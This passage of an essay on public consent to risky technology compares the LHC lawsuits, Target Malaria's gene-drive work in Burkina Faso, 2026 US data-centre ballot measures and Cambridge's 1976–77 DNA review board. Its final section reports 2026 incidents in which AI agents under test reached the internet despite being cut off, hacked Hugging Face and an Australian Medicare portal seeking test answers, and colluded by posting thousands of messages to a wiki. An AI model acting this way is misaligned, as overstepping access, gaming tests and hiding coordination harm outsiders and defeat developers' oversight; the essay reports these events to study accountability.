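The judges found that Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", which was too speculative to count as an injury. According to Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, they also noted that the United States did not control the LHC, so an order against American agencies might not have stopped it. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) made the same point in a brief it filed on behalf of physicists, including two Nobel prize winners, saying that the United States provided only 10% of the LHC's funding.

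According to Tan, an editor of a technology law review, the US government had also argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him, because the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. This argument is more worrying because, if courts accepted it, people could sue a company that endangered one street but not one that endangered everyone. The US Supreme Court had rejected that result in a 1973 case about railway freight charges, saying that if people could not sue because many others were also injured, nobody could challenge the most widespread harms. The appeal judges did not need the government's argument, since they thought the threat itself was not credible. Sharing a risk with everyone else therefore does not automatically prevent a person from suing, but they have to show that the risk is real.

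A German woman's legal challenge to CERN's particle collider also failed. Courts in North Rhine-Westphalia turned her down in 2008, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). The judges said she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). However large the disaster she feared, she still had to explain how it would happen. In a later German ruling, judges relied on CERN's own reports from 2003 and 2008 to find a hazard impossible, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

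The courts probably reached the right result, because the scientific case for safety was strong. Their approach would work less well for frontier AI if judges relied in the same way on a developer's own safety reports. Someone suing an American developer in the United States would have some advantages over Wagner. The court could give the developer orders, and the July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that a model can harm strangers. But the break-in was a much smaller harm than a pandemic or a loss of control, so a plaintiff who wanted to stop a training run because of those dangers would still have to persuade a judge that they were more than speculation.

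### Where the collider comparison fails

AI developers have no natural evidence of safety comparable to the Moon's survival of cosmic rays. Their only record is earlier training runs. By the physicists' reasoning, 100 runs without a catastrophe would limit the risk to about 1 in 100 per run, and only if the next run resembled the others. But developers start a new run because they expect it to produce a more capable model, so it will differ from earlier runs in the way that matters most to the risk.

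The physicists also had a well-tested theory that predicted zero risk. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a model will be able to do after training, and they disagree about the chance of disaster. A calculation like Kent's would be easy to do for AI, but it would rely on someone's opinion of how likely a disaster is.

The comparison overstates the risk from AI in one respect, because models can cause limited harm first, as OpenAI's agents did. That gives developers and governments a chance to stop before something worse happens, whereas the feared collider accident would have come with no smaller accidents to learn from. But an AI developer that delays a run may lose customers to a competitor, while neither Brookhaven nor CERN expected to sell what its collider produced.

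The colliders are still a useful precedent for publishing a safety case before an experiment begins. Physicists did this for a risk they believed to be zero, so AI developers can hardly call it excessive for a risk they take seriously. The colliders offer almost no guidance on whom to ask, however. Governments funded and authorised them, but neither laboratory consulted the public about whether to accept the risk.

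### A gene built to spread

An animal normally passes a given genetic change to about half of its offspring. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* explains that a gene drive raises the share to nearly 100%. The change can therefore spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, is developing a drive that makes female mosquitoes unable to produce eggs. In large laboratory cages, whole populations collapsed within a year.

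Gene drives could prevent many deaths from malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. But researchers could not recall a gene drive after releasing it, and Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* warns that its spread across borders may be inevitable. Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*.

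In Burkina Faso, where malaria kills about 14,000 people a year, the consortium decided to work up to a gene drive in stages. It would first release sterile male mosquitoes, and later males that father mostly sons. Neither type carries a gene drive. The consortium wanted to learn how modified mosquitoes survive and move, and to give the authorities and villagers some experience of the technology.

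### Whom Target Malaria asked

The first release took place in Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds in the west of the country. A local census in 2014 counted about 759 inhabitants, according to *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal*. Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*, describe how the project chose whom to involve. Their account is detailed and admits several faults, but they worked on the project themselves. They divided people into three groups:

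- **The village.** Project staff met the people of Bana as often as weekly before important steps. They used pictures and a play to explain the plan, and worked out a glossary with the villagers for ideas that had no word in the local language. The village could refuse the release.
- **Regional and national organisations.** Ministries, members of parliament, regional authorities and campaign groups, including opponents of biotechnology, received information and in some cases a consultation. Meetings took place up to once a month.
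- **The wider public.** Everyone else could follow the project on the radio and in newspapers.

Only the first group had a right to refuse consent, though the project also needed a permit from the national regulators. Target Malaria had promised not to act without the informed agreement of the people directly affected, whom it took to be the villagers.

Recording that agreement took long discussions, because people in Bana traditionally rely on the spoken word while the researchers needed written evidence. The project interviewed residents about how the village makes decisions and listed people who could speak for the village. Staff checked the list with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and then presented it to a meeting of the whole village. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed a four-page form on the village's behalf. Households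 could refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes in their homes, but they could not opt out of the release.

In 2017, two of the project's staff from outside Burkina Faso and one external expert audited its work against 49 criteria. They found that people in Bana generally understood the plan, but people in Souroukoudingan, a second village where the project worked, and at regional and national level understood it less well. The project gave them more information before it asked Bana for a formal decision.

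A survey in early 2019, mostly of household heads, found that 143 of 148 people agreed with the release. Only 76 of 126, or 60%, could describe what it would involve (the paper gives 56%). The others knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. Dozens of people must therefore have supported a release they could not describe, and their support falls short of Tuler and Webler's standard for informed consent.

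On 1 July 2019 the researchers released about 6,400 modified, sterile males and 8,500 unmodified mosquitoes. The modified males could leave no descendants, so the residents of Bana were a reasonable approximation of the public affected by the release.

In *Cutting Corners on Consent*, the journalist Moloo doubted that even Bana had properly consented. On two visits she found political leaders in the village centre hostile to her questions, and people on the outskirts who knew little about the project. Nearby villages also seemed poorly informed. She went with activists on one trip and did not do a survey, so her account doesn't show how common this was. It is still a useful check on the project's own reports, because the villagers got their information from the organisation that wanted their agreement.

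Moloo's criticism is strongest for the release of gene-drive mosquitoes, which has not happened yet. High winds can carry mosquitoes for hundreds of miles, and a gene drive is meant to keep spreading, so she concludes that researchers would need consent from people far beyond the release site. If Target Malaria kept its promise to the people "directly affected", it might have to ask most people in the regions of Africa where the mosquitoes live, whose consent four signatures could not represent.

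### What governments agreed in 2018

In November 2018, 196 countries discussed gene drives at a meeting in Egypt under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting nature. Some governments and many campaigners wanted a moratorium. The meeting produced a call for precaution instead, which the campaigners still hailed as a landmark, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2018).

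The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* calls on governments to consider introducing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only under three conditions. The first two are that scientists have assessed the risks case by case and that measures are in place to manage them. The third is that, "where appropriate", the consent of "potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities is sought or obtained". The text gives three versions of this consent: "prior and informed consent", "free, prior and informed consent" or "approval and involvement". The third condition applies "where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation".

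Like Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, the phrase "potentially affected" covers people whom a release might reach as well as those it certainly will. The rest of the sentence removes much of this protection. A government could say that consent was not appropriate, or that its own laws did not require it. Because consent need only be "sought or obtained", a government could even ask a community, hear a refusal and go ahead. The text also covers only indigenous peoples and local communities, so the residents of a large city downwind might not count. It doesn't specify how far a local community extends when the organism keeps moving.

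Moloo described the agreement as requiring organisations to obtain consent, but it is weaker than that. The agreement does at least mention the people at risk as well as their governments. If governments adopted similar wording for open weights, "potentially affected" would cover nearly everyone, and whether anyone had a real say would depend on the other qualifications.

### The village agrees and the state refuses

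In July 2025 Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved the second stage. The national health research ethics committee also approved it, and the villages where the project worked had agreed too, according to Target Malaria (2025). On 11 August researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan. Almost all the offspring these mosquitoes could produce would be male, but they again carried no gene drive.

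A week later police searched the research institute and sealed its laboratories. On 22 August the government ended the project throughout the country. Scientists killed the mosquitoes still in the laboratory, and a government team sprayed insecticide in the village to kill those already released, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025).

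Patinvoh's *Burkina* (2025) noted that the ministry's announcement gave no clear reasons. UA.News later reported that the authorities had cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reported that a national coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. It isn't clear how much this influenced the government, which is led by a military officer, Captain Ibrahim Traoré.

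The halt shows that a local agreement does little to protect a project if the national government changes its mind. It is less clear whether the government spoke for the wider public. Most people in Burkina Faso had only been informed about the project, so they had neither accepted nor rejected it, and they had not elected the government that did reject it. The authorities could still act on the refusal because these mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive and would have died out eventually even without the insecticide. If they had carried one, a decision to stop a week after the release might have come too late.

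Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's public health agency, argues that each African country should assess the evidence for itself and make the final decision on gene drives. This would be fairer than leaving it to foreign scientists and donors. But a gene drive that one country accepted could spread to a neighbour that had refused it. Each country would have the final decision only if the first release required the agreement of every country the gene drive might reach.

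### Where the gene-drive comparison fails

Target Malaria's stages resemble the steps in releasing an AI model. Releasing sterile mosquitoes is like running a model on the developer's own servers, since the organisation can end either experiment. Releasing a gene drive is like releasing a model's weights openly. In both cases the organisation loses that control at the last step, so agreement to an earlier step should not count as agreement to the last.

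Gene-drive mosquitoes spread across land, generation by generation. People near the release, such as the villagers of Bana, would encounter them first, so researchers could start there and work outwards to the rest of the affected public in the region and neighbouring countries. They could also leave out places where the mosquitoes cannot live. Open weights can reach every continent within hours, so the developer has no equivalent local community to consult first.

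A gene drive also does roughly one thing, to a few closely related species, without further human decisions. People who download a model can retrain it, remove its safeguards and use it in ways the developer never considered. Target Malaria could give villagers a fairly complete account of its mosquitoes. A developer could describe the model it was about to release but not what strangers would turn it into, so anyone it asked for consent would be agreeing to something much less definite.

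Many of the people who would live with a gene drive against malaria would also benefit from it, because they are the ones who catch the disease. That gives them a reason to consider the proposal seriously and to accept some risk. By contrast, the benefits of open weights go first to people with the computers and skills to use them, so someone whose local hospital loses its records in a cyberattack aided by the model may have had no use for it.

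## Host towns: the 2026 votes on AI data centres

Some towns can vote on the data centres where companies train and run frontier models, though not on the models themselves. On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and in 40 cases they chose to limit the centres or express opposition to them. Bonatesta (2026) reported the tally in *Voters favored limiting data center development* for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The votes show that host communities can refuse data centres. They are much weaker evidence about whether people accept the risks of frontier AI, because the measures concerned land, electricity and water.

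### What the measures did

In about a third of the contests, voters limited data centres by voting no to a measure that favoured them.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
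| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Opening particular land to data centres | 5 | Rejected |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Extra review of large projects (Harwood) | 1 | Rejected |

Nine of these measures were non-binding, so they amounted to consultation. Most of the others gave voters real power over what companies could build.

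The most common approach was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, according to a law-firm analysis in The National Law Review. This allows what most people would consider a normal data centre but excludes the huge campuses that companies build for AI, such as the one at Harwood, North Dakota, which will draw 280 megawatts. Critics question whether the 25-megawatt figure has a clear technical basis. Like the radiation limit for reactor zones, it is a threshold that people had to choose. Other places limited water use. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

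Two measures gave voters something close to a right of consent over individual projects. Grove City, Ohio, must now hold a citywide vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, must hold one if a project on a particular industrial site would cost more than $450 million. Grove City's measure passed with 54.6% of the vote, whereas Ohio's full and partial bans won between 61% and 82%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). These votes took place in different towns, but they suggest that voting on each project was less popular than banning projects in advance.

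Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, counted 45 measures on the same day, with Harwood again the only exception. Its tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes any measure whose ballot question is about data centres. Maine may account for much of the difference from Ballotpedia's 41. Ballotpedia's categories include four measures from the state, but Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) listed eight towns there with measures on the ballot. Some early reports gave lower totals because towns were still counting votes. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 33 restrictions had passed and six more were on course to pass.

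### Who put them on the ballot

Residents rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to a Capital B report that Mother Jones republished. In Upper Sandusky, an Ohio town of 6,600, a company had proposed a $900 million project with data centres and a gas power plant. Residents worked with lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a statewide coalition, to draft a ban on large data centres. They had heard that they needed 155 valid signatures and handed in 301. Officials accepted 192, then told them that the city's charter required 212. With hours left, the residents went out again and finished with 229, as Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* recounts. By then, public pressure had led the company to withdraw its zoning request.

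Ohio voters also recalled three commissioners in Piqua and the mayor of Urbana, all of whom had supported data centres. At least 70% of voters backed each recall. Voters in these two cities seem to have shared Tuler and Webler's doubt that councillors have a mandate to accept such a project for everyone else.

Most of the measures will affect future projects more than current ones. WVXU reports that Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, and The National Law Review notes that state law often protects existing approvals. Towns that voted early enough therefore got something like a veto, but where the council had already approved a project, the vote mostly gave residents a say over later ones.

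Four more measures were due in December, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Two were in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters on 1 December approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, as Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. Clarksville joined Harwood as an exception, but the project was already under construction and the vote decided only how to finance it. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on 8 December on a moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, a week later on a ban.

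### Harwood

Harwood is a town of about 900 people, ten miles from Fargo. In July 2025 its mayor, Blake Hankey, and the mayor of Fargo both signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital, a Texas company that builds data centres. Rogelberg (2026) notes in her Fortune report on the town, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, that the Fargo Forum revealed the agreements.

The $3 billion data centre project in Harwood became public on 18 August (Dubensky, *Data Center Proposed for Harwood Prompts Anger*, 2025). The city council gave its final approval 23 days later by rezoning 320 acres of farmland, while opponents pressed signs against the windows of City Hall (Dubensky, *Harwood Signs Off on Data Center*, 2025). Construction began in September. Applied Digital told Fortune that it holds town halls and one-to-one meetings well beyond what the law requires. Such meetings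 can inform residents, but with only three weeks to study a project of this size, residents can do little to change it.

Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, formed a group called Voices of Harwood. It drafted an amendment to the city's charter and gathered 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the 40 it needed. For large developments, the amendment would have required:

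- an independent professional review of the technical information;
- more information for the public;
- at least one public hearing;
- written findings, backed by "substantial" evidence, before the city could approve the project.

These requirements would not have applied to the data centre already under construction, as Greenwood (2026) explains in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. They also would not have given residents a right of consent, because the council could have held the hearing, published its findings and still approved the next project against residents' wishes.

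The amendment lost by 325 votes to 105 on 3 November. Supporters argued that the first project had caught the town by surprise and that people who live beside such a development deserve a say in it. Swartz also worried about noise, because an elementary school is within about a mile of the site. Hankey objected that the amendment would also have covered other businesses, and that its requirements would have been too expensive for a small city. The regional chamber of commerce told voters the amendment would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026), which draws on Fortune's report. The lower figure is more than $300 per resident.

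The town also had a lot to lose if the developer left. Blueconomy's *Harwood, l'unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center* reports that the data centre should bring in about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times the town's total for 2024. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, councilman Chris Higgins warned that Applied Digital might try to take its site out of the city if the amendment passed.

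The wording on the ballot may also have affected the result. Swartz complained that the town had rewritten the summary to make the amendment sound more burdensome, and said he would have voted against it himself if he had known nothing else about it. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports both his complaint and the view of Matt Gardner, who heads the North Dakota League of Cities, that the vote is a good example of local decision-making because residents got to choose how to handle this kind of development. Residents did have a real choice about future projects, but they had not been given a vote on the project that started the dispute.

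Headlines that Harwood voted "in favor of data centers" therefore overstate the result. Even Hankey, who won, said the vote was not a referendum on data centres. A resident could welcome the existing project and support the amendment, or dislike the project and oppose the amendment because of its cost.

Some of the people who objected most strongly could not vote. *Proposed Harwood data center presentation draws opposition* (McDonald, 2025) reports that, before the first public meeting, Hankey said Harwood's citizens were mostly curious and the hostile complaints came only from Fargo and from Moorhead, across the state line in Minnesota. He seems to have thought this made the complaints less important. But people in Fargo might share the water supply, the electricity grid and the traffic, which would put them in much the same position as Stockholm's commuters.

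### What voters were deciding about

Most of the evidence about voters' motives concerns local burdens. Ohioans already struggling with their bills told WVXU they feared that data centres would raise electricity prices. Others mentioned noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret. In Upper Sandusky, people wanted to know how the project would affect their water and bills, and Angela Huffman, an organiser, said they saw it as a threat to their rural way of life (Tom's Guide, *A town of 6,600 people took on a $900 million AI data*). At an open house in August, residents near the Mandan site raised concerns about infrastructure costs, constant noise and the closeness of schools (Achterling, 2026, *Residents voice concerns over Mandan data center during town hall*).

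Many people also cared about who decides. An organiser in Sunbury, Ohio, where voters blocked a $2 billion Amazon project, said the ban gave residents more of a say in what happens to their community. The complaint about having too little say resembles one people make about frontier AI, but a town can answer it by voting on each data centre, which gives no one outside the town a say in what companies train there.

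There is less evidence of fear of AI itself. Route Fifty's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025) reported that a Harwood resident warned at a September 2025 meeting that people were too eager "to jump on the AI bandwagon", but the drawbacks she had researched were power consumption and quality of life. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so someone worried about an AI-enabled pandemic and someone worried about an electricity bill would have given the same answer. Supporters of data centres did not necessarily like AI, either. One Harwood resident came to support the project after the local electricity cooperative assured him that it would not raise bills, and said he did so because it was good for the town, not because he liked data centres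 or AI.

The votes were therefore mainly about the buildings. Fear of AI may have made some people more willing to reject them, but the limits voters approved apply whether a data centre trains frontier models or streams films. A developer could have met most of the objections by making its data centre quiet, paying for its own power plant and using little water, but these changes would not have made its models safer.

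Even the burdens of the buildings can extend beyond the host town. Noise fades within a few miles, but WVXU reports that demand from data centres is driving up energy costs across Ohio. Households elsewhere in the state may pay more because of a data centre they couldn't vote on.

### Using permits to control training

Some campaigners want to use control over data centres to gain control over AI models. In a column for The Progressive, activists from several social movements argue that advanced AI depends on things the public can regulate, because the largest models need huge clusters of chips, housed in data centres that require land, permits, electricity and water. The activists call for a moratorium on new facilities and computing capacity intended for training the largest frontier models until there are enforceable standards for safety, the environment and transparency. They also want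 to require developers to get a licence before training powerful systems and to accept independent evaluations.

One advantage of this proposal is that the public could set conditions before the risk begins, since a company has to get permission for a data centre before it can train anything there. A 280-megawatt building is also much easier to find than a copied file of model weights. And without a licensing system for training runs, a building permit may be one of the few approvals a developer needs from anyone outside the company.

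Towns seldom know what a data centre will be used to compute. In Hermantown, a suburb of Duluth, Minnesota, officials had talked with developers for well over a year about a data centre called "Project Loon". When MPR News (2025) reported on the plan, the city would say only that a "Fortune 50" company was behind it. In Harwood, Applied Digital announced a lease with an unnamed customer a month after construction began. The customer turned out to be Oracle, which rents computing power to other companies, so even residents who knew Oracle was the customer would not know whose models the data centre would train or run.

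A ban on nondisclosure agreements would help. In April 2026, Harmony, a small city in Minnesota, was considering one for data-centre projects, according to the city's *Harmony Data Center Ordinance Planning Process Overview* (2026). But openness when the city grants the permit would not be enough, because a data centre can host many training runs over the years, and the models that will most worry people in five years' time do not exist yet. The town would have to make the permit conditional on later disclosures or on a licence from someone able to judge each run. It would then need inspectors to check that the company was meeting those conditions, and a town of 900 people is unlikely to employ any.

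A company can also go elsewhere if a town refuses it. Applied Digital first considered building in Fargo but moved to Harwood after objecting to Fargo's building and franchise fees. Hankey defended his nondisclosure agreement in an interview that Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* relays from Business Insider, saying that without it the data centre would almost certainly be in Fargo, with no tax revenue for Harwood. If neighbouring towns compete for property tax, each has a reason to ask the developer fewer questions.

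A developer needs only one town to agree to host its data centre. If 100 towns could host it and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all 100 would refuse would be about 1 in 38,000. Towns' decisions are connected, because a campaign that wins in one town encourages others, as happened in Ohio, which makes a unanimous refusal more likely. But the developer might not need a new town, since it could use existing data centres for its most valuable training runs and move less urgent work elsewhere. The National Law Review expects new local limits to make existing capacity more valuable.

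Statewide rules would make it harder for a developer to avoid restrictions by moving to another town, and a state can afford technical staff that a town cannot. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would prohibit large data centres. The governor-elect of Texas has called for an immediate moratorium on new projects there until the state has more thorough regulations. But these proposals cover data centres in general, so they would delay those used for hospital records and film streaming as well as those used for frontier training. A developer could also still go to another state or country.

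Local permits are also a poor way to get consent, because a town can consent only for its own residents. The municipal vetoes over nuclear sites in Sweden and Finland have the same limit, but the people with the vote there face a larger risk than most outsiders. With diffuse risks from AI, nearly all the expected harm falls outside the town, as in the earlier worked example. The town would have a strong reason to accept, because it would collect the property tax and bear a tiny part of the risk.

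Refusing a project differs from approving one, because a town doesn't need to represent the world to slow down a project that might endanger the world. People elsewhere would be no less safe if the town's motive were concern for its water. Those who wanted the project's benefits could fairly complain that a few hundred voters had blocked it. But for someone who thinks frontier training is dangerous, local vetoes could be a useful way to slow it, even though local approval would not count as consent.

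In *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026) define a social licence as the informal acceptance of a project by the people who live with its consequences. A company can lack this acceptance even when it has every permit. The paper recommends a more cooperative approach, including citizens' assemblies, in which a group of residents hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations. An assembly would probably have served Harwood better than three weeks of meetings. But Verhulst and Chwalisz treat the harms of data centres as local. That is fair for water and noise, but it leaves out the risks from the AI models inside the data centres.

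### Cambridge, 1976–77

Half a century earlier, Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated research whose feared harms would have spread beyond the city. In 1976 Harvard University planned to build a laboratory there for work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, often inside bacteria. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause an epidemic. New US government guidelines sorted the experiments by how much containment they needed, from P1, little more than ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, for the most dangerous work. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory.

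The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings that summer, where scientists argued on both sides. The city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended, and the city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to investigate. The board's eight members were local residents, including a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a former mayor, and none of them did recombinant DNA research. They spent about four months questioning scientists and reading the evidence, and staged a debate modelled on a trial so that each side had to answer the other.

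In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead, with stricter safeguards than the government required. It also insisted that scientists should not settle such questions among themselves, and that the pursuit of knowledge did not justify putting the public at risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. The following month the council turned most of the board's recommendations into an ordinance. The ordinance made the government's guidelines, which had applied only to federally funded research, binding on everyone in the city. It also banned P4 experiments, required health monitoring for laboratory workers, and set up a permanent committee to oversee the research.

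Cambridge avoided the biggest problem with using data-centre permits because it regulated the experiments as well as the building. Harvard had to explain what it planned to do, and the rules could change with the type of research. A town could try the same approach by requiring developers to report each large training run and show that they had met safety standards. The board is also good evidence that people without specialist training can reach a sensible decision on a technical risk if they have enough time and hear from experts who disagree.

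Few towns that host data centres have Cambridge's advantages, however. Cambridge had about 100,000 residents and two leading research universities, so experts on both sides could easily attend the hearings. It could also start from detailed federal guidelines, whereas AI researchers have no agreed scale for how much containment a training run needs. Harvard was unlikely to leave over a few extra safeguards, and its biologists worked in the laboratory that the city wanted to regulate. An AI developer's researchers can control a training run from another state, so they may have little reason to care what the host town thinks.

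Even in Cambridge, some of the work could be done elsewhere. Federal rules in 1978 required P4 containment for cloning the human insulin gene, so a Harvard team took its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. The city's ban was only part of the reason, since Harvard had no P4 laboratory. People living near Porton Down had played no part in the Cambridge debate, and the city's ban did not protect them.

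People in Boston, just across the river, also had no say in the board's decision to allow P3 research, although an epidemic could have reached them within days. The city had asked the board to consider public health in Cambridge. The board's safeguards would have helped protect everyone by keeping bacteria inside the laboratory. But if the board had been too lenient, people far beyond Cambridge would have shared the consequences of a decision that eight of its residents had recommended. A national or international body could use the same method for frontier training runs, but draw members from a much wider public and give them the power to stop a run as well as recommend safeguards.

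## Outsiders: the AI incidents of 2026 and the people AI laws count

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into computer systems belonging to outsiders. The companies' accounts mention no deaths or injuries, and the damage was tiny compared with the disasters their safety rules describe. But the incidents provide a list of real people and organisations affected by a model before its release, which no risk estimate can offer. Few of them had any connection with the developer, and some found out weeks or months later. AI laws in Europe and the United States would have done little for them, because those laws mostly require developers to inform governments.

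### Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. Agents stuck on the test guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

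Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its models until 20 July, and made its role public the next day. A company with a weaker security team might not have noticed the intrusion at all.

There were other victims. On 9 July an agent took control of part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI (2026) also reported that its agents had entered four accounts on four other services. OpenAI was still notifying the owners of such services on 28 July, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

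OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet even though it was supposed to be cut off. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. If OpenAI had been required to warn outsiders, it could have told them about the agent's internet access in May.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that should each have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

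METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that the text notes every removal important to its conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its editing. The report is a good check on OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour, but it does not survey the people they affected, because nobody asked METR to do so.

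### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

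Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI maintains that the agent saw no personal health records.

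Reports differ on the extent of the problem. Information Age reports that at least five federal and state government websites were involved and that some of the data was not public. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the only confirmed unauthorised access was to the Medicare portal, and that the agents' dealings with the other sites involved public information.

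Australia had not agreed to the test and had no reason to know about it. But once the email arrived, it could respond, and it could point to an injury of its own, unlike a country that faces only a share of a diffuse risk. It set up a task force, questioned a senior executive in public and began considering a law that would make companies report such incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a law. The company also promised to notify victims at once in future, even with partial information, and said it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

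### A forgotten wiki and a hundred notices

Smaller victims had less power to get answers. DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when OpenAI's agents began using it to leave each other messages. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective counted roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). At some point a moderator started deleting the pages by hand. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode on 5 September, the day after the researchers published their report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

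Fortune (2026) reports that the same agents also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. These harms are minor, but they matter here because the teacher is far removed from any frontier AI company.

Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company's explanation that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. That describes the rules fairly, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not have written to the wiki's owner. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to Sam Altman in which the senator complained that the agents' activities went well beyond what OpenAI had disclosed. Eight days later, OpenAI described six more incidents, the first reports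 under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's (2026) *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Not all of them had been hacked, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the owner meant the information to be public. Hugging Face remained the most severe case, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, going back to November 2025, with some 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Outsiders have neither the records nor the chips, so a full list of the people these models affected can come only from the developer, if it chooses to search for them.

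Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site.

### Victims chosen by the test questions

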